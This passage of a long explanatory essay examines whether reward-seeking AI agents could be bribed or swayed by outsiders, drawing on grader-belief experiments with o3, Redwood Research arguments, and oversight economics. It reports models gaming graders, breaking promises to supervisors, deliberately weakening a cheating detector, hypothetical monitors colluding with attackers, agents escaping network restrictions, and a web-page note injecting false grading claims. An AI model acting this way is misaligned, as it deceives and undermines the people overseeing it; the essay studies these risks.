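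Claude Haiku 5.5 players rarely offered the leader anything, and leaders often imposed heavier fines on those who did. But refusing bribes did not make these leaders effective, and the Claude groups earned less than the GPT groups in every matching condition. Baltaji and Varshney attribute the Claude groups' losses partly to badly judged fines, which destroyed points without persuading players to contribute enough.

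Letting everyone see past contributions, offers to the leader and fines often lowered group earnings. Under GPT leaders who pursued only their own points, offers quadrupled and group earnings fell by another 7.3%, perhaps because the players could now see that paying worked. When the group included the program that paid and never contributed, disclosure lowered earnings in all the Claude groups and in two of the three kinds of GPT group. Without that program, disclosure raised earnings by 9.1% in Claude groups whose leaders put the group first.

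The groups were small and had explicit instructions to be selfish. The players also saw everything at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing bribes from the effect of seeing others contribute nothing. A travel site that published hotel B's commission would inform a different audience, travellers, who could use the information to protect themselves. But hotel A would also learn how much it has to pay.

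## Would a reward-seeking agent follow an outsider who promises reward?

The players in the bribery game pursued points because they were told to. A reward-seeking agent would pursue reward without being told to, so anyone who could plausibly offer it reward might be able to influence it. Turner and his critics disagreed about whether training produces such agents, and researchers have since started to measure whether it does.

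### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

A grader is the program or model that scores an agent's work. An agent that tries to please the grader behaves the same way as one that tries to do what its developer intended, as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader and measured how the models' behaviour changed (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an AI safety lab.

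The researchers could have described the grader's wishes in a prompt, but a capable model may disbelieve the description or take it for a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users against the grader because it thought graders would reward this, so it looked loyal to users while still seeking the grader's reward.

Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the beliefs into the models. For example, they described an imaginary world in which OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer for-loops (a longer way). They used a language model to write about 4,600 documents on each party's preference, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. They trained one copy of the tested model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents covered only what each party wanted, because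 a model trained on descriptions of other AIs writing comprehensions might simply imitate them.

The test only worked if the two parties disagreed. In earlier experiments with one party at a time, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started writing them. A single planted preference could therefore change a model's behaviour even if the model did not care about the party that held it.

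Let $G$ be the grader, $D$ the other party and $f$ a feature such as comprehensions. If $R$ is the share of programs that contain $f$, the gap in the grader's favour is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $G_f$ means that the grader prefers $f$ and $D_{\neg f}$ that the other party prefers the alternative. If comprehensions appear in 70% of the first copy's programs and 30% of the second's, the gap is 40 points. It would be zero for a model that ignored both parties and negative for one that followed $D$. When averaging over tasks, the researchers use log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, in place of $R$, because a feature that already appears 95% of the time can't rise by more than 5 points.

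The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version showed large gaps in favour of the party it had been trained to please. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, also covers models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had developed a weaker tendency to cheat.

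### How far o3 sided with its grader

Højmark and colleagues then tested several stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They used three choices of coding style: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors gracefully or stopping immediately.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew from early to late stages, although the trend was stronger on some sets than others. When the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law against one another, the gaps stayed fairly flat and close to zero. If training had simply made the model more obedient, those gaps should have changed too.

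The researchers also tested a choice that matters more than quotation marks. The agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its task without that tool. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other version reversed the two. The table shows how often the agent broke its promise:

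| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78, or from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The late model usually did what the grader wanted, breaking its promise when the leadership wanted honesty and keeping it when the leadership wanted the task done.

The 87% was also close to the late model's rate before it had read any documents, so that model may already have been acting as if the grader rewarded finishing the task. Both sets of documents brought the early model's rate well below where it started, perhaps because they contained so much about honesty. A second test, in which an agent suffers negative consequences unless it falsifies reports for a regulator, showed the same growing dependence on the grader.

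This is the best evidence so far that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking, and it counts somewhat against Turner's prediction that this wouldn't happen spontaneously. But these were unfinished models without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that people used. They also come from coding and similar agent tasks, where models get a lot of reinforcement learning and clues about grading are common. The same model might focus much less on graders in an ordinary conversation.

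The method doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it for some other purpose. This matters because, according to the same team's *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, the strongest case for expecting a reward-seeker to resist correction applies to a model that pleases its overseers now in order to do something else later.

There is also evidence from tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. Two o3 versions discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and aimed their final action at the grader in 39% to 42%, so their written reasoning didn't reveal every case. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 had internal representations connected with graders. When researchers counteracted these representations, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less training reward.

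### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to study when reward-seeking should emerge. In the model, reasoning about reward competes with behaviours that earn reward without such reasoning. More diverse training favours reasoning about reward.

A general motive can have a large advantage over narrow ones when training covers many tasks. As a rough example, suppose a training run rewards 1,000 successful attempts, spread evenly across tasks. With 10 tasks, training could strengthen a trick that works on only one task up to 100 times. With 1,000 tasks, it could strengthen each such trick only once, but it could strengthen the habit of working out what the grader wants up to 1,000 times.

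Reward-seeking can therefore start out very rare and still win. In the model, the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when both starting probability and diversity are plotted on logarithmic scales, so multiplying the diversity by a fixed factor can offset each tenfold drop in the starting probability. The o3 results fit this account but don't test it, because the researchers compared stages of one run rather than runs with more and less varied tasks.

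### Pretending to be the grader

In the o3 experiments, the models acted on false beliefs about what the grader would reward, since nobody rewarded comprehensions or broken promises. This suggests that an outsider could influence a reward-seeker without giving it any reward.

A few lines of text about a reward are sometimes enough to change what an agent does. In an example that Højmark and colleagues picked out as striking, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A late version of o3 reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4. A hotel could similarly hide a note in its web page claiming that an automatic evaluation gives full marks for booking there. The booking agent may know that web pages have no authority to instruct it and still treat the note as information about how it will be graded.

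Reward-seekers can also make such mistakes without anyone deceiving them. Højmark and colleagues point out that current models are sometimes wrong about whether a grader is present or what it rewards, but expect further training to reduce these errors. That seems likely for graders used in training, but less likely for fake ones that a model encounters only afterwards.

### What would a stranger have to offer?

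An outsider making a real offer has to promise something the agent wants, and "reward" can mean several things. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research uses the term "fitness-seekers", by analogy with evolutionary fitness, for agents whose goals are close to whatever gets behaviour selected in training or for deployment.

The classic reward-seeker tries to get a high reward for the current episode, meaning all the actions that share one reward. For the booking agent, that might be everything from the first search to the final report. A stranger's promise of a perfect score for this booking would influence the agent if it believed the stranger could change the score, but a promise about next month's bookings would not.

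An agent could instead want the strongest possible reinforcement of the action it is taking now. In reinforcement learning, this depends on the return, the sum of the rewards that follow the action:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 1,000 steps away has about 0.004% of the weight of an immediate one, so a promise of distant reward would have almost no effect. But developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end, which counts equally for every step. Under this training, the agent would behave just like the one that wants reward for the episode.

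The third kind of agent wants to be the model that people deploy, and will give up reward for that. Offering it a thousand thumbs-ups would be pointless if accepting them might lead the developer to withdraw it. But a hotel chain could offer to use the model in all its hotels, and the offer would be believable because customers influence which models stay in use. The risk of discovery would still give the agent a reason to refuse, so it would be most open to doing favours that nobody could detect.

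Real agents would probably have mixed motives. The booking agent might care mostly about finding good rooms and only a little about its score. A stranger's promise would then affect its choice only when the rooms were about equally good.

### The argument about distant incentives

In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), Mallen compares a reward-motivated AI to a hungry dog. The dog does what its trainer asks because it expects food, but it is less helpful if food has spilled nearby. The worry is that developers control an AI's reward during training but can't stop others from offering it reward later or elsewhere.

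Mallen made this argument in *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, which Redwood Research published in February 2026. Combined with the organisation's later work on fitness-seekers, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent chooses its actions according to the reward it expects.
2. The reward costs almost nothing to provide, so anyone with the means can afford it.
3. An outsider might gain the means later, for example by stealing the agent's weights or taking control of the company that trains it.
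4. The agent cares about reward that comes late or from outside its current training.
5. It thinks the outsider has a realistic chance of gaining control, and would then pay.
6. Helping the outsider costs the agent less reward now than it expects to gain later, and it doesn't expect the developer to make a better offer.

If all this is true, the agent has a reason to help the outsider against its own developer. Although it only wants a high score, it might behave like a schemer by hiding its motives, undermining the developer's control, or letting through attacks it is supposed to detect.

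The o3 experiments support the claim that some models act on their beliefs about reward. They didn't include an outsider who offered reward in return for help, and they provide no evidence that a model would wait for a promised reward. Redwood Research calls its own analysis speculative and considers it plausible but quite uncertain that an outsider could influence an agent without communicating with it.

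The agent would also have to understand its situation well enough to work out who might control its reward, what that party would want, and how to help without being noticed. A booking agent that only predicts which hotel will get a good rating does none of this.

### How could reward arrive years late?

The policy-gradient update can use a reward assigned years after the action. A foreign state that obtained a model and its logs in 2030 could reinforce a booking the agent made in 2026 by assigning it a reward of 1 and running the update.

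The hotel couldn't do this, since it has neither the model's weights nor the equipment for training. Unless the developer trains on outside ratings, the hotel can't deliver the training reward it promises. Mallen's own example of an outsider is a competing nation.

An outsider could also promise to simulate the agent's situation many times and reward the simulated copies that help. If the agent can't tell whether it is the original or a copy, it has to consider that it might be rewarded for helping.

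How much this should influence the agent depends on an unsettled question in probability. Suppose it believes there is a 1% chance that someone will run 10,000 copies of its situation. It could conclude that its own chance of being a copy is about 1%, or it could weight each possibility by the number of copies in it. The second method gives $0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 100$ expected copies for every original, so the chance of being a copy is $100/101$, or about 99%. Some philosophers defend each method, and there is no evidence here about which one a language model would use, if it considered the matter at all.

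### Does the agent care about anything after the episode?

Many reward-seekers might have no interest in rewards that come after the current episode. Woodruff and Mallen (2026), in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, compare agents that care only about reward in the current episode with agents that care about reward more broadly, such as reward for every model that shares their weights. They think a broad interest could come from training text, which usually refers to an AI by one name, as if all its copies were one individual.

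Training can discourage a model from caring about future episodes. Suppose a developer asks a model to confess whether it cheated on a task, and rewards the confession separately. A model that cares about future episodes might hide the trick so that it can use it again, and get a low score for its confession. Training would favour a model that cares only about the current episode, because it would confess and score well.

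But this pressure exists only when one episode affects another, which Woodruff and Mallen think is uncommon in current training. A model that cares about future episodes could also learn to hide that it does during training. Woodruff and Mallen estimate a 55% chance that a near-future reward-seeker would care only about the current episode, a 25% chance that it would care about later reward and protect that goal, and a 20% chance that it would care about later reward but not protect that goal.

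These are personal estimates, and the evidence behind them is thin. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to cheat and then asked it to write a prompt for detecting cheating. It deliberately wrote a weak one. The detector would not have been used on that episode, so the model seemed to have some interest in later ones. But Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes expresses concern about the end of a conversation, which suggests that it partly identifies with a single conversation rather than with all its copies.

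An agent can care about only one episode without being impatient. It might care only about the reward for today's booking but not mind whether that reward arrives in a second or in four years. We can learn little about this from training, because the rewards in training normally arrive soon. The theft in 2030 would appeal to such an agent, even though it has no interest in any other booking.

An outsider's promise to simulate the agent and reward it inside the simulation could influence even an agent that cares only about reward in the current episode. The agent might already be in such a simulation, in which case the reward would come at the end of this episode. A short horizon therefore protects well against promises of later reward, but much less well against promises involving simulations.

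### Would the promise be kept?

A promise of reward may be easy to keep, but an outsider who already has what they wanted may have no reason to keep it. Philosophers call this problem Parfit's hitchhiker, after Derek Parfit. A traveller stranded in the desert promises to pay a driver for a lift into town. Once they arrive, the traveller gains nothing by paying, so a driver who foresees this won't offer the lift.

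The problem is especially serious if the outsider is another reward-seeking AI. Redwood Research argues that reward-seekers will probably follow causal decision theory, which means choosing the action with the best effects. It reasons that reinforcement learning strengthens actions that cause high reward, and keeping a promise after the other side has delivered doesn't cause any. A reward-seeker would therefore break a promise that nothing forced it to keep, and another reward-seeker could predict this.

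In reply, Redwood Research points out that keeping the promise would take few resources. An AI in full control of the reward system could reward every action that had helped it, and even slight goodwill or a vague sense that good deals are worth honouring might be enough to make it do so. This is plausible, but the AI would have to work out which agents had helped, because agents would have no reason to take the risk of helping if all of them were rewarded regardless.

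An AI with larger ambitions may be more believable, because it could have its own reasons to keep its promises. Redwood Research describes one such agent recruiting other copies through shared memory or hidden messages. Most copies might want only their own reward, which a single ambitious copy could offer them. The offer would become more credible as the AIs' chances of taking over improved.

It is harder to see how an agent could act on promises that nobody has made, because it would have to guess who will hold power in future and what they will wish it had done. If two rival states are equally likely to win and would reward opposite actions, their incentives cancel out. They wouldn't cancel out if both states wanted the developer to lose control, which is the case Redwood Research is worried about.

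### Offers that cost nothing now

Even a believable promise has to compete with the reward the agent would lose today. Let $q$ be the probability that the outsider gains control and pays, $B$ the promised reward, $\delta$ the weight the agent gives to late reward (from 0 to 1), and $L$ the reward it loses now. If the developer is offering nothing comparable, the agent accepts when

$$\delta q B > L$$

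Suppose the agent thinks the outsider has a 2% chance of success and gives late reward half the weight of immediate reward. A promised score of 1 is worth $0.5 \times 0.02 \times 1 = 0.01$ to the agent. If booking the wrong hotel would lower the traveller's rating by $L = 0.3$, the agent refuses. If the traveller would be equally satisfied with either hotel, $L = 0$ and the agent accepts.

The outsider could try to outweigh the 0.3 by promising a score of 1,000, which would be worth 10 by the same formula. This works only if the agent values huge rewards in proportion to their size. Some training methods limit how much one update can change an action's probability, so raising the reward beyond a certain point has no further effect. Redwood Research suggests that an agent trained this way might care about reward only up to a limit. If the limit is a score of 1, no promise could be worth more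 than 0.01 to it.

Training discourages an agent from accepting offers that reduce its reward, but only if it gets such offers in training. If accepting an offer doesn't reduce its reward, training may not discourage it. The simple learner from earlier subtracts its average reward from each reward before updating. If both hotels earn 0.8, the average is 0.8, so the score for either choice is zero and neither probability changes. An agent that started with a slight tendency to please outsiders would keep it.

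This could matter most when an AI monitors another AI. A reward-seeking monitor would normally have no reason to protect the agent it watches, even a copy of itself, because a correct report earns reward. But if an attack is too subtle for the developer to confirm, reporting it may earn nothing. A promise from the attacker could then determine whether the monitor reports the attack, even if $q$ is very small.

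Højmark and colleagues' method could be adapted to test this. Two copies of a model would learn from documents that the developer's grader has no preference about quotation marks. One copy would also learn that an outsider expects to obtain the weights and reinforce single quotation marks, and the other that the outsider expects to reinforce double ones. If the copies then used different quotation marks, they might be responding to the promise, though the researchers would have to rule out that the documents had just made one style more prominent. A second version could have the grader slightly prefer one style, to see how much reward the models would give up.

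### When nobody is training the agent

A deployed agent often gets no training reward, and it isn't clear what a reward-seeker would then try to do. Redwood Research distinguishes two kinds of agent. One always acts as if it were in training, however strong the evidence that it isn't, and the other cares less about reward as it becomes more confident that it is deployed.

There is some reason to expect training to favour agents that always assume they are being graded, because an agent that wrongly concludes during training that it has been deployed may stop trying and lose reward. But training would do little to favour them if models in training never become as confident of being deployed as they would be in real use.

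An agent that always acts as if it were in training would probably treat a stranger's offer as part of a test. Some models already react this way. When researchers told them that a grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted different things, one model decided that the grader's stated preference was a trap and sided with the leadership. An agent might similarly refuse an outsider's genuine offer for the sake of its grade.

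An agent that cares less about reward once it is deployed is harder to predict. It might find the stranger's offer more attractive because no other reward is available. It might reconsider what it wants, which Redwood Research thinks could have almost any outcome. Or its other motives might take over, and if the booking agent had learned to care about travellers as well as ratings, it would ignore the stranger's thousand thumbs-ups and keep the reservation.

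## How can developers limit the pull of outside rewards?

Developers have mostly dealt with outside rewards one signal at a time. OpenAI promised tests for sycophancy after the GPT-4o update, Williams and colleagues filtered harmful conversations out of their training data, and Cursor changed a reward that had taught its agent to avoid edits. None of these fixes would prevent a new outside reward, such as a hotel offering money to a booking agent. Broader remedies are meant to change which rewards the agent cares about, or how much it would lose by accepting one.

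### Rules about whose wishes count

The simplest remedy is to write down whom the model works for and train it to behave accordingly. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this, and both generally put the company first, then the operator, then the user.

In Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, this order is only a rough guide. A travel site may tell Claude to discuss only hotels, but it may not turn Claude against the traveller's basic interests. OpenAI's system is more formal. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI assigns a level of authority to each of its own policies and to each instruction.

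Like OpenAI, Anthropic gives outsiders no authority. It asks Claude to treat instructions in emails, web pages and search results as information rather than as commands. If a hotel's page tells AI agents to book there, Claude should treat that instruction as a fact about the hotel. Anthropic also wants Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and to keep its values under persistent pressure.

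OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the ranking is essentially unchanged, but that the spec now lists manipulation by third parties as one of three sources of risk. The new version also warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", which is the kind of model the GPT-4o update produced.

Another new rule could help against outsiders who pretend to be the grader. Under it, OpenAI's models should treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like a test or a training run. So a note on a hotel's page claiming that the booking is only an evaluation shouldn't make the agent careless. But the rule mentions only side effects, which Mowshowitz finds odd, and booking the wrong hotel would be a direct effect.

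These documents describe how the models ought to behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". When OpenAI measured compliance with the Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s, clearly better than earlier models. But the score covers the whole document, so it gives little indication of how a model would handle a bribe.

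Like a thumbs-down, an offer may not contain an instruction, so the ranking doesn't determine how an agent should respond to it. For example, "We pay agents €50 per booking" is a statement about the hotel. Ignoring every such statement would be a mistake, because the hotel might be offering a discount that the traveller would want. A better rule would be to count an offer only as far as it benefits the traveller. In the earlier formula for bribes, this means setting $\lambda$, the weight the agent gives to money for itself, to zero.

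The more basic objection is that a reward-seeker may follow the rules only because it expects the grader to enforce them. Redwood Research suggests training a model on documents such as the Model Spec before reinforcement learning, so that the intended motives are already prominent and reward-seeking is less likely to develop. It expects this to work less well with more reinforcement learning, because longer training can gradually remove any trait that earns a low reward.

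### Training copies for different paymasters

Ordinary training gives an agent little reason to prefer the developer's rewards to anyone else's. When only the developer offers rewards, an agent that pursues anyone's rewards behaves the same as one that pursues only the developer's. To distinguish the two, training has to include competing rewards from another source.

To limit the pull of outside rewards, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research has proposed training copies of an agent in situations that look identical to them, with different people designing the reward for different copies. The developer then deploys only the copy trained on the developer's own reward. For this to work, the agent must believe that the other people's rewards are real, so some copies actually have to receive them.

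Suppose the booking agent must choose between two equally good hotels, A and B. It knows that it is one of ten copies. One copy will get a reward of 1 for choosing A, which the developer prefers, and the other nine will get a reward of 1 for choosing B, which an outsider prefers. The agent can't tell which copy it is. If it thinks it is equally likely to be any of the ten, it expects a reward of 0.9 from choosing B and 0.1 from choosing A, so it has a reason to choose B.

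Training then makes the copies behave differently. In the developer's copy, choosing A earns a reward of 1 and choosing B earns nothing, so the update makes A more likely. The other nine copies learn to choose B, and the developer discards them. The remaining copy has learned to do what the developer rewards, even though it had reason to expect more reward from the outsider.

This training is aimed at the most exotic offers in the previous section, such as a promise to simulate the agent thousands of times and reward the simulated copies. Ideally, an agent trained this way would not care how many copies an outsider could reward.

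The agent could also learn something much narrower, such as to prefer hotel A, or to side with the developer only in exercises of this kind. Varying the tasks and the outsiders would make the first less likely, but not the second. An agent that cares about later rewards could also go along with the exercise without changing what it wants. Redwood Research presents the scheme as a proposal, without experimental results. Developers could check whether it had worked by using the test described earlier, in which two copies learn that an outsider will reward different quotation marks.

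More simply, a developer could state in the model's rules that it should ignore rewards from outsiders, or train it to refuse hypothetical and staged offers. However, a model that suspects a test may refuse only to get a good grade in training.

Developers could also make their own statements about reward easier to trust. Redwood Research recommends that they describe the reward honestly in a designated part of the prompt, so that the model learns to believe what it reads there. The model would then have a more reliable source to weigh against a hotel's note about an imaginary grader. This depends on the developer staying honest after training too, because Redwood Research expects capable agents to find out during deployment if the developer has been lying, and to stop believing what the developer tells them.

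None of this helps if the developer trains the agent on thumbs-up ratings from hotel staff posing as travellers, because the outsiders' reward is then part of the developer's own training reward.

### Giving the agent the reward it wants

Some unwanted motives, such as an agent's desire for a high score on its current task, would take little to satisfy. If the developer provides the score anyway, the agent has less reason to seek it elsewhere. Redwood Research calls this satiation. Developers give the agent most of what it wants on every task unless they catch it behaving dangerously, and may add a small bonus for good work.

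Satiation works by giving the agent more to lose. In the previous section's example, a stranger's promise was worth 0.01 to the agent. Suppose the agent expects a reward of only 0.1 on a difficult task, and accepting the stranger's offer carries a 5% chance of losing it. The expected loss is $0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.005$, so the agent accepts. If the developer guarantees a reward of 0.9 for honest work, the expected loss rises to $0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.045$ and the agent refuses.

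The guarantee makes no difference if the agent is certain that nobody will find out, because it has nothing to lose by accepting. It also works only for agents with modest wants. Some may want more than a number in a record, such as an actual update to a set of weights. The developer could compute such an update and never deploy the result, but doing this for every output would make the model roughly 70% more expensive to run. Satisfying an agent that wants to be the model people deploy would cost much more.

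The developer also has to find out what the agent wants. It could offer the agent a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble on getting whatever it wants most, then raise the payment until the agent prefers it. Mallen tried something like this with Claude Opus 4.6, offering it either a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for good work, or a 90% chance of any cheap thing it liked. In one trial Claude reluctantly chose the donation, and in the other it declined to choose. It mostly denied having such preferences. Perhaps it has none, or perhaps it thought admitting to them would look bad, but we can't tell which from two conversations.

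The main worry is that a satisfied agent would do less work. The prospect of reward may be what keeps a coding agent working after its program fails the tests for the tenth time. Even if the agent's other motives are good, they may be poorly balanced without the desire for reward, because training tuned them to work alongside it.

A little extra training could restore the lost effort, since the agent already has the ability, but the training might also make the agent harder to satisfy, much as people get used to a pay rise. Satiation could also improve the work that matters most. An agent trying to get a high score puts its effort into whatever the grader can check. If the score is guaranteed, an agent that also wants to be helpful can concentrate on the parts nobody checks. The booking agent, for example, might spend its time finding a quiet room instead of writing a cheerful report.

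The second reply depends on the agent's other motives. Suppose reward accounts for 90% of an agent's motivation and a desire for power accounts for the rest. Once it has its reward, the desire for power may determine most of what it does, although it would still be motivated to protect its guaranteed score. Satiation is therefore much better suited to an agent that is basically decent apart from wanting high scores, and a developer would need some evidence that its agent is like this. Redwood Research doesn't think the approach would keep working for AIs far more capable than people.

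### Making a deal with an AI

Developers can satiate an agent by giving it what it wants without conditions, or they can make a deal, promising it a reward for good behaviour. The reward could be almost anything. In one simple model of such deals, an AI wants exactly seventeen tungsten cubes on the moon on Christmas Day 2100, and its developers promise to put them there if it works honestly from 2026 to 2030.

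The promise could change the AI's behaviour in two ways. The first is instrumental, because honest work becomes a way for the AI to achieve its goal of getting the cubes. The second is non-instrumental and works through habits and principles. People who have accepted a fair deal are less likely to cheat, and a model trained on human writing may have picked up the same tendency.

Let $t$ be the probability the AI gives to the developers trying to keep their promise, assuming they remain in control and judge that it behaved well. In the model, the AI complies with probability

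$$P(\text{comply}) = \sigma\big(\Lambda(t) + \beta\,\Delta(t)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same kind of function as before, turning any number into a probability. $\Lambda(t)$ is the AI's inclination to comply out of habit and principle. $\Delta(t)$ is how much compliance improves its chance of getting the cubes, compared with defiance, and $\beta$ is how strongly it pursues that goal.

Suppose defiance has a 10% chance of success, which would certainly bring the cubes. If it fails, the developers notice 80% of the time and withhold payment. For simplicity, suppose also that they never wrongly accuse an honest AI, and that they can deliver the cubes if they try. Compliance then brings the cubes with probability $t$, while defiance brings them with probability $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 \times t$, so

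$$\Delta(t) = t - (0.1 + 0.18t) = 0.82t - 0.1$$

The deal gives the AI a selfish reason to comply once $t$ is above about 12%. With $t = 0.5$, $\Delta$ is 0.31, compared with −0.1 without the deal.

To see how the channels combine, let $\beta = 5$ and suppose that the deal raises $\Lambda$ from 1 to 2:

| What the deal changes | Probability of compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no deal) | 62% |
| Only habit and principle | 82% |
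| Only the chance of getting the cubes | 93% |
| Both | 97% |

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how $\Lambda$ depends on $t$ in a real model. If an AI hardly pursues its goals, $\beta$ is close to zero and a deal works almost entirely through the AI's sense of fairness. Deals can also backfire if developers often accuse honest AIs and seldom notice dishonest ones. A more believable promise then makes defiance more attractive, because a defiant AI that fails is more likely to collect the payment than an honest one.

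The model leaves out competing offers, which are the main concern here. A rival company could promise eighteen months of computing time, or only the same cubes. The AI's sense of fairness may help a developer that made its deal first, because accepting a rival's offer would mean breaking a promise. But an AI that had already made an agreement with an outsider might feel bound by it for the same reason.

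The hardest part is getting the AI to believe the developer's promise of payment. A person can consult a lawyer or ask former employees whether the company paid them. An AI's beliefs come largely from its developer, which can train false beliefs into it and stage the same offer many times as a test, so the AI may be unable to tell a genuine offer from a fake one. The developer may also have less reason to pay once the work is finished.

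Developers could build a record of keeping small promises, including those made during experiments, as Mallen did by donating the money Claude had chosen. They could also set up outside institutions to hold them to their promises. Both would take time, and an AI might still suspect that the record was fake.

Redwood Research expects that training an agent to believe outsiders will never gain the power to reward it would have undesirable side effects, such as worse strategic advice because the agent has false beliefs about the world. This training would also give the agent a good reason to distrust the developer's own promises.

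### How large must a penalty be?

The remaining remedy is to check some of the agent's work and penalise misconduct. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, start from a standard result in the economics of crime, which is that a penalty deters misconduct when the expected penalty exceeds the gain. An outsider's offer can be added as a further gain. If $p$ is the probability of detection, $s$ the penalty, $g$ the gain from the violation itself and $o$ the outside offer, the condition becomes

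$$p\,s > g + o$$

Suppose that booking the wrong hotel gains the agent 1, that the hotel offers it another 2, and that the developer detects 10% of such bookings. To deter the agent, the expected penalty, $0.1 \times s$, must exceed 3, so the penalty $s$ must exceed 30. Without the hotel's offer, a penalty just above 10 would be enough. Each 1 the hotel adds to its offer raises the required penalty by 10. If the developer detected half of these bookings, a penalty above 6 would deter the agent even with the offer.

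With people, a large penalty can only partly replace frequent checks, because nobody can pay a fine larger than their wealth and workers want compensation for the risk of being punished by mistake. Gans and Holden point out that an AI company writes the agent's objective and can therefore choose the size of the penalty. In their model, rare audits can then deter every kind of agent if the evidence survives, the agent can't find out in advance what the company will check, and the company can make the penalty large enough.

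If an agent can destroy the evidence by giving up less than it gains from the violation, no penalty will deter every agent, because the chance of detection can fall to zero. An outside offer makes this worse because it increases how much an agent would give up to avoid detection. An agent with a gain of 1 would give up at most 1, but with the hotel's offer it would give up as much as 3. More auditing also gives the agents that still misbehave more reason to hide it. If a company catches fewer violations, there may be fewer of them, or they may be better hidden.

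If an agent can learn beforehand which bookings the company will check, it can behave well on those and accept the hotel's money on the rest. Raising the penalty from 30 to 300 wouldn't help if the agent could be sure of avoiding it.

The penalty may also be limited. If the developer can only withhold the task's reward of 1, the expected penalty is at most 1 even when detection is certain, well short of the 3 required. An agent's own wants can impose a similar limit, because an agent that cares about reward only within a narrow range won't be much deterred by a penalty of 30.

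Gans and Holden apply their analysis to an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke out of their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents expected no penalty worse than disqualification, which would have lost them only the credit for the task. Most of the tasks they discussed with one another had never been solved by an OpenAI model, so an honest attempt was likely to earn no credit. An unauthorised attempt was therefore never worse for them than giving up, and agents that thought they were already disqualified had no credit to lose.

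Among other remedies, Gans and Holden recommend giving agents credit for stopping, which lowers the gain from misconduct without requiring better detection. If the booking agent earned 0.8 for admitting that it couldn't find a suitable room, the gain from a violation would fall from 1 to 0.2, and the penalty needed to outweigh the hotel's offer would fall from 30 to 22. Without the offer, the penalty needed would fall from 10 to 2.

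All of this assumes that the agent anticipates the penalty and wants to avoid it. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a penalty on paper need not change how an agent ranks its options. A penalty in training, as explained earlier, works even if the agent doesn't anticipate it. But for the same reason, the hotel's offer of 2 has no effect during training, so a penalty of 11 would be enough to make the violation unprofitable on average. If the deployed agent then meets the hotel's offer and cares about it, its training will have prepared it for a gain of 1, but the actual gain is 3.
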